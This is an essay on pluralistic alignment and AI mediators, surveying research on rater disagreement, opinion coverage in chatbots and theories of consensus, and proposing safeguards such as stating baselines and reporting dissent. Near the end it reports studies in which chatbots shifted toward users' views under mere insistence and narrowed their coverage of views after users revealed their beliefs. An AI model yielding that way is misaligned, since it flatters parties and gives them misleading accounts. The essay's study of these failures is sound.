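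In the data that companies use for training, people often disagree about which of two answers is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found such disagreement in 39 percent of the pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in another, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Standard reward models still tended to score one answer clearly higher. A model that learned ranges of scores was better at telling divided cases from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

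These disagreements were often about an answer's length, its format or its reading of an ambiguous request, and most were not about moral or political values. A chatbot can satisfy each user's preferences separately, so the 39 percent figure is weak evidence of how often users have conflicts that a mediator would recognize.

More ratings per answer also make disagreement easier to see. If a population is evenly divided between two answers, three randomly chosen people will all pick the same one a quarter of the time, and the dataset will record a unanimous preference. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each item, 31,250 in total, and found that people often disagreed widely about which of two answers to an open-ended question was better.

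Another approach is to train several reward models and keep them separate. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) aims for a set in which, if 60 percent of people prefer one answer to another, about 60 percent of the reward models score it higher. The paper proves that a fairly small set can come close to this, so a company would not need one model for every person. But a chatbot still has to respond when the reward models disagree. It could present both answers or ask what the user wants, whereas a city would have to choose a policy.

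Collecting better ratings cannot reveal a preference for an answer that raters are never shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or individual freedom. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same requests. In English, the models' answers covered a narrow range that matched only 41 percent of people's preference scores.

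When the researchers asked a model the same question four times, on average only 15 percent of the resulting sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. When they asked for four answers at once and told the model to make them represent diverse values, the share rose to 60 percent. They used this method to build a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. An AI mediator that generates several proposals should probably generate them together, with a similar instruction, because proposals it writes independently may all favor the same kind of compromise.

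### How many views users see

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the range of opinion appears in chatbots' answers. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States. Each participant wrote an opinion on three of 60 questions, voted on other people's opinions, and rated how well eight models' answers represented their own view. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, and counted an answer as covering a group's view if the group's members gave that answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

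The models covered between 35 and 41 percent of the views on average. Covering one view per question would have scored 17 percent. Even all eight models together covered only 69 percent. All eight date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Meta wanted Llama 4, one of these models, to be able to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue", according to Poole-Dayan and colleagues. But many issues have more than two sides. The researchers found six distinct views on gun control, and about 61 percent of participants supported the most popular one. On a question about carbon emissions, Llama 4 Maverick represented a minority that wanted to protect the economy, while OpenAI's o4-mini represented only the majority that wanted more regulation.

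Meta also wanted Llama not to favor some views over others. A model can seem neutral by giving a vague, centrist answer that leaves out most of what people think. Among seven of the models, other raters tended to see those that covered more views as more politically slanted. With so few models, this correlation (−0.41) could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason to measure neutrality and coverage separately.

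*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives, where an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarize their answers. However, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views after users revealed their own beliefs. This is a particular risk for AI mediators, which have to ask people what they believe.

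### What to do with a real conflict

After people have seen the range of views, a city still has to decide what to do about its streets. Political theorists and AI researchers have proposed several ways for people to make such choices, and they disagree about what an agreement is worth.

**Reasoned consensus.** Habermas wanted people to test a rule by giving each other reasons. *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (Mouffe, 2000) summarizes this approach as giving everyone an equal chance to speak, question others and change the agenda. On this view, a compromise that only balances the parties' interests is not enough. The approach is attractive because reasons can exclude some kinds of pressure. The employee with an overtime claim may accept $6,000 because her rent is due, but that is not a reason for her employer to owe her less.

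The main objection is that people may exchange every reason they have and still disagree. A machine also probably could not carry out this exchange for them. Habermas (1998) criticized Immanuel Kant for assuming that each person could imagine themselves in everyone else's situation. He thought people had to test a rule together, each from their own understanding of themselves and the world. Using a model to predict which statement residents will accept is much like relying on the imagination he distrusted.

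**Open opposition.** The political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks some conflicts between values have no rational solution. She argues that democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She sees compromises as "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation". On this view, an AI mediator that turned a dispute over car-free streets into a pleasant statement about safety would make it harder for the losing side to organize and try again. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, disagreements and emotional responses can also help people understand each other's values.

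But the city still has to decide which streets to close this year, and Mouffe's theory gives little guidance. The theory also requires some consensus, because adversaries have to share a commitment to liberty and equality even if they interpret those values differently. Mouffe also argues that legitimacy always rests partly on successful power, which makes it harder to explain what is wrong with a settlement that a rich party imposes on a poor one.

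**Terms that each could reasonably accept.** Contractualism is the view that moral rules get their authority from an agreement among free and equal people. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, in which an action is permissible if nobody could reasonably reject the principles behind it. People may object on their own behalf, but only in terms that anyone in their position could use. When the people affected cannot negotiate, an AI could work out what they would all accept, a method called virtual bargaining.

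This approach can protect people who have poor alternatives to an agreement. Anyone who depends on wages could object to a principle that lets employers pay workers less than they are owed because they cannot afford to wait for the full amount. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) therefore argues that an AI system's goals and standards should be justifiable to each person they affect, and that producing mutual benefit is not enough.

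Not every contractualist proposal gives this protection. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems approximate what ideal bargainers would agree to if they had unlimited time and information. It assumes the aim is mutual benefit, and mentions maximizing the product of everyone's gains as one possible rule. If the system measures those gains from each party's fallback, a party with a poor fallback can still get worse terms, as the employee who had to borrow did. The paper also mentions Scanlon's test as an alternative.

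A more general objection is that people who would hypothetically consent to a rule have not actually consented to it. Someone has to decide which objections are reasonable, and a resident the system expected to accept a rule may well reject it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also considers letting people who cannot agree each use an AI system that pursues their own goals. This is harmless when their goals do not interact, but otherwise it could lead to exploitation or conflicts that hurt everyone.

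People can also leave the choice to voters or to an accountable body, such as a court or an elected council. In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers argues that democracy lets people lose a decision and keep their political standing, because they can challenge the decision later. Her example of a good use of AI is Team Mirai, a Japanese party whose chatbot answered more than 38,000 questions from voters and collected over 6,000 suggestions before a lower house election in 2026. The party then decided which concerns to represent, and voters decided whether to support the party, which won 11 seats.

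In a vote, a majority can outvote the same minority every time, even on matters the minority cares about much more. Letting students vote on what the chatbot should say would not improve the outcome in the Pell Grant example. An accountable body can also inherit the choices of whoever built its tools. Wichers notes that Team Mirai's software blocked certain terms, and that the party relied on Anthropic's model Claude, which had its own restrictions.

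Wichers considers the Habermas Machine incompatible with this kind of democracy because its designers chose agreement as the goal before anyone deliberated. That objection is weaker if a council treats the machine's statement as advice, as the developers intend, and also learns what residents disagree about.

When no further change would benefit every party, the best default for an AI mediator seems to be to let someone else decide. The parties usually have a court, an arbitrator or a council that can do so and be held accountable for the decision. Scanlon's test is still useful for spotting terms that one party accepts only out of need. What the mediator tells the parties and the people who will decide then matters a great deal.

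### Safeguards for an AI mediator

The simplest safeguard is to state the baseline. When the mediator in the deposit dispute suggests $1,200, it could write: "Compared with going to court, this leaves you both better off. Compared with your provisional agreement, it moves $300 from the tenant to the landlord." Both sentences are true, and a tenant who saw only the first could easily misunderstand the offer.

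The baseline is only as accurate as the estimate of the tenant's chance of winning in court, which is uncertain. The mediator should give this estimate as a range, and ideally someone who does not work for the mediator's operator should check it.

The second sentence of that message also shows who loses. The same approach could cover people outside the negotiation, such as the library reader who would have to sit in a draft. Naming the losers may make a deal harder to reach, which is a real drawback if the deal is worth making, but nobody can compensate losers without knowing about them.

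When a group endorses a statement, the mediator can report the dissent alongside it. In the town budget dispute, it could write that 96 of 100 residents want to spend the money fairly, that 60 want most of it to go to the library, and that 40 want most of it to go to the pool. Sorensen and colleagues suggest including numbers to avoid false balance. In a group of five, however, reporting one dissenter may reveal who it was, so members should be able to decide how much detail to publish.

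A mediator that offers several points on the Pareto frontier makes it clearer that the parties still have a choice. In the iron, coal and sulfur task, it could recommend the trade of iron for coal and list several sulfur prices, with each side's total profit at each price. A list can still be biased. If the mediator offered only prices A, B and C, every option would favor the buyer. The mediator should therefore include, for each side, the best deal that the other might accept, and explain how it chose the rest.

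Sometimes the most useful thing a mediator can report is that it found no joint gain. It should say that this finding covers only the options it examined, because another, such as opening a window in the next room, may exist. It should also say whether both parties would be better off with a deal than without one, as the buyer and seller of the car would.

These safeguards are useful only if the mediator keeps to them when a party objects. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested a related ability in two chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Using questions about contested values, they examined whether the models changed position under pressure because the user gave a new reason or only because the user insisted. Both models tended to move toward the user's view, and they scored poorly on how far their revisions were based on reasons.

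The test was small, with 198 samples for Claude and 100 for GPT-4o, and neither model was mediating between two people. Someone also has to judge which reasons for changing position count as principled, which the researchers acknowledge is difficult. But the behavior they describe would undermine most of these safeguards. For example, a landlord who complained about the sentence on the $300 might persuade the mediator to delete it.

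In a direct test, researchers could randomly assign parties to see a proposal with or without the baseline and the losses. They would give everyone known payoffs, then count how many people accepted deals worse than their fallbacks and how many rejected good ones. Both counts are needed because a warning that made people suspicious of every proposal would protect some from bad deals but lead others to reject good ones.

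Vishwarupe and colleagues also argue that testing the model alone is not enough, because the company's feedback system can reward agreement. If parties give lower ratings to a mediator that tells them who loses, and the company trains the next version on those ratings, that version could stop telling them, even if no one decided to remove this safeguard.
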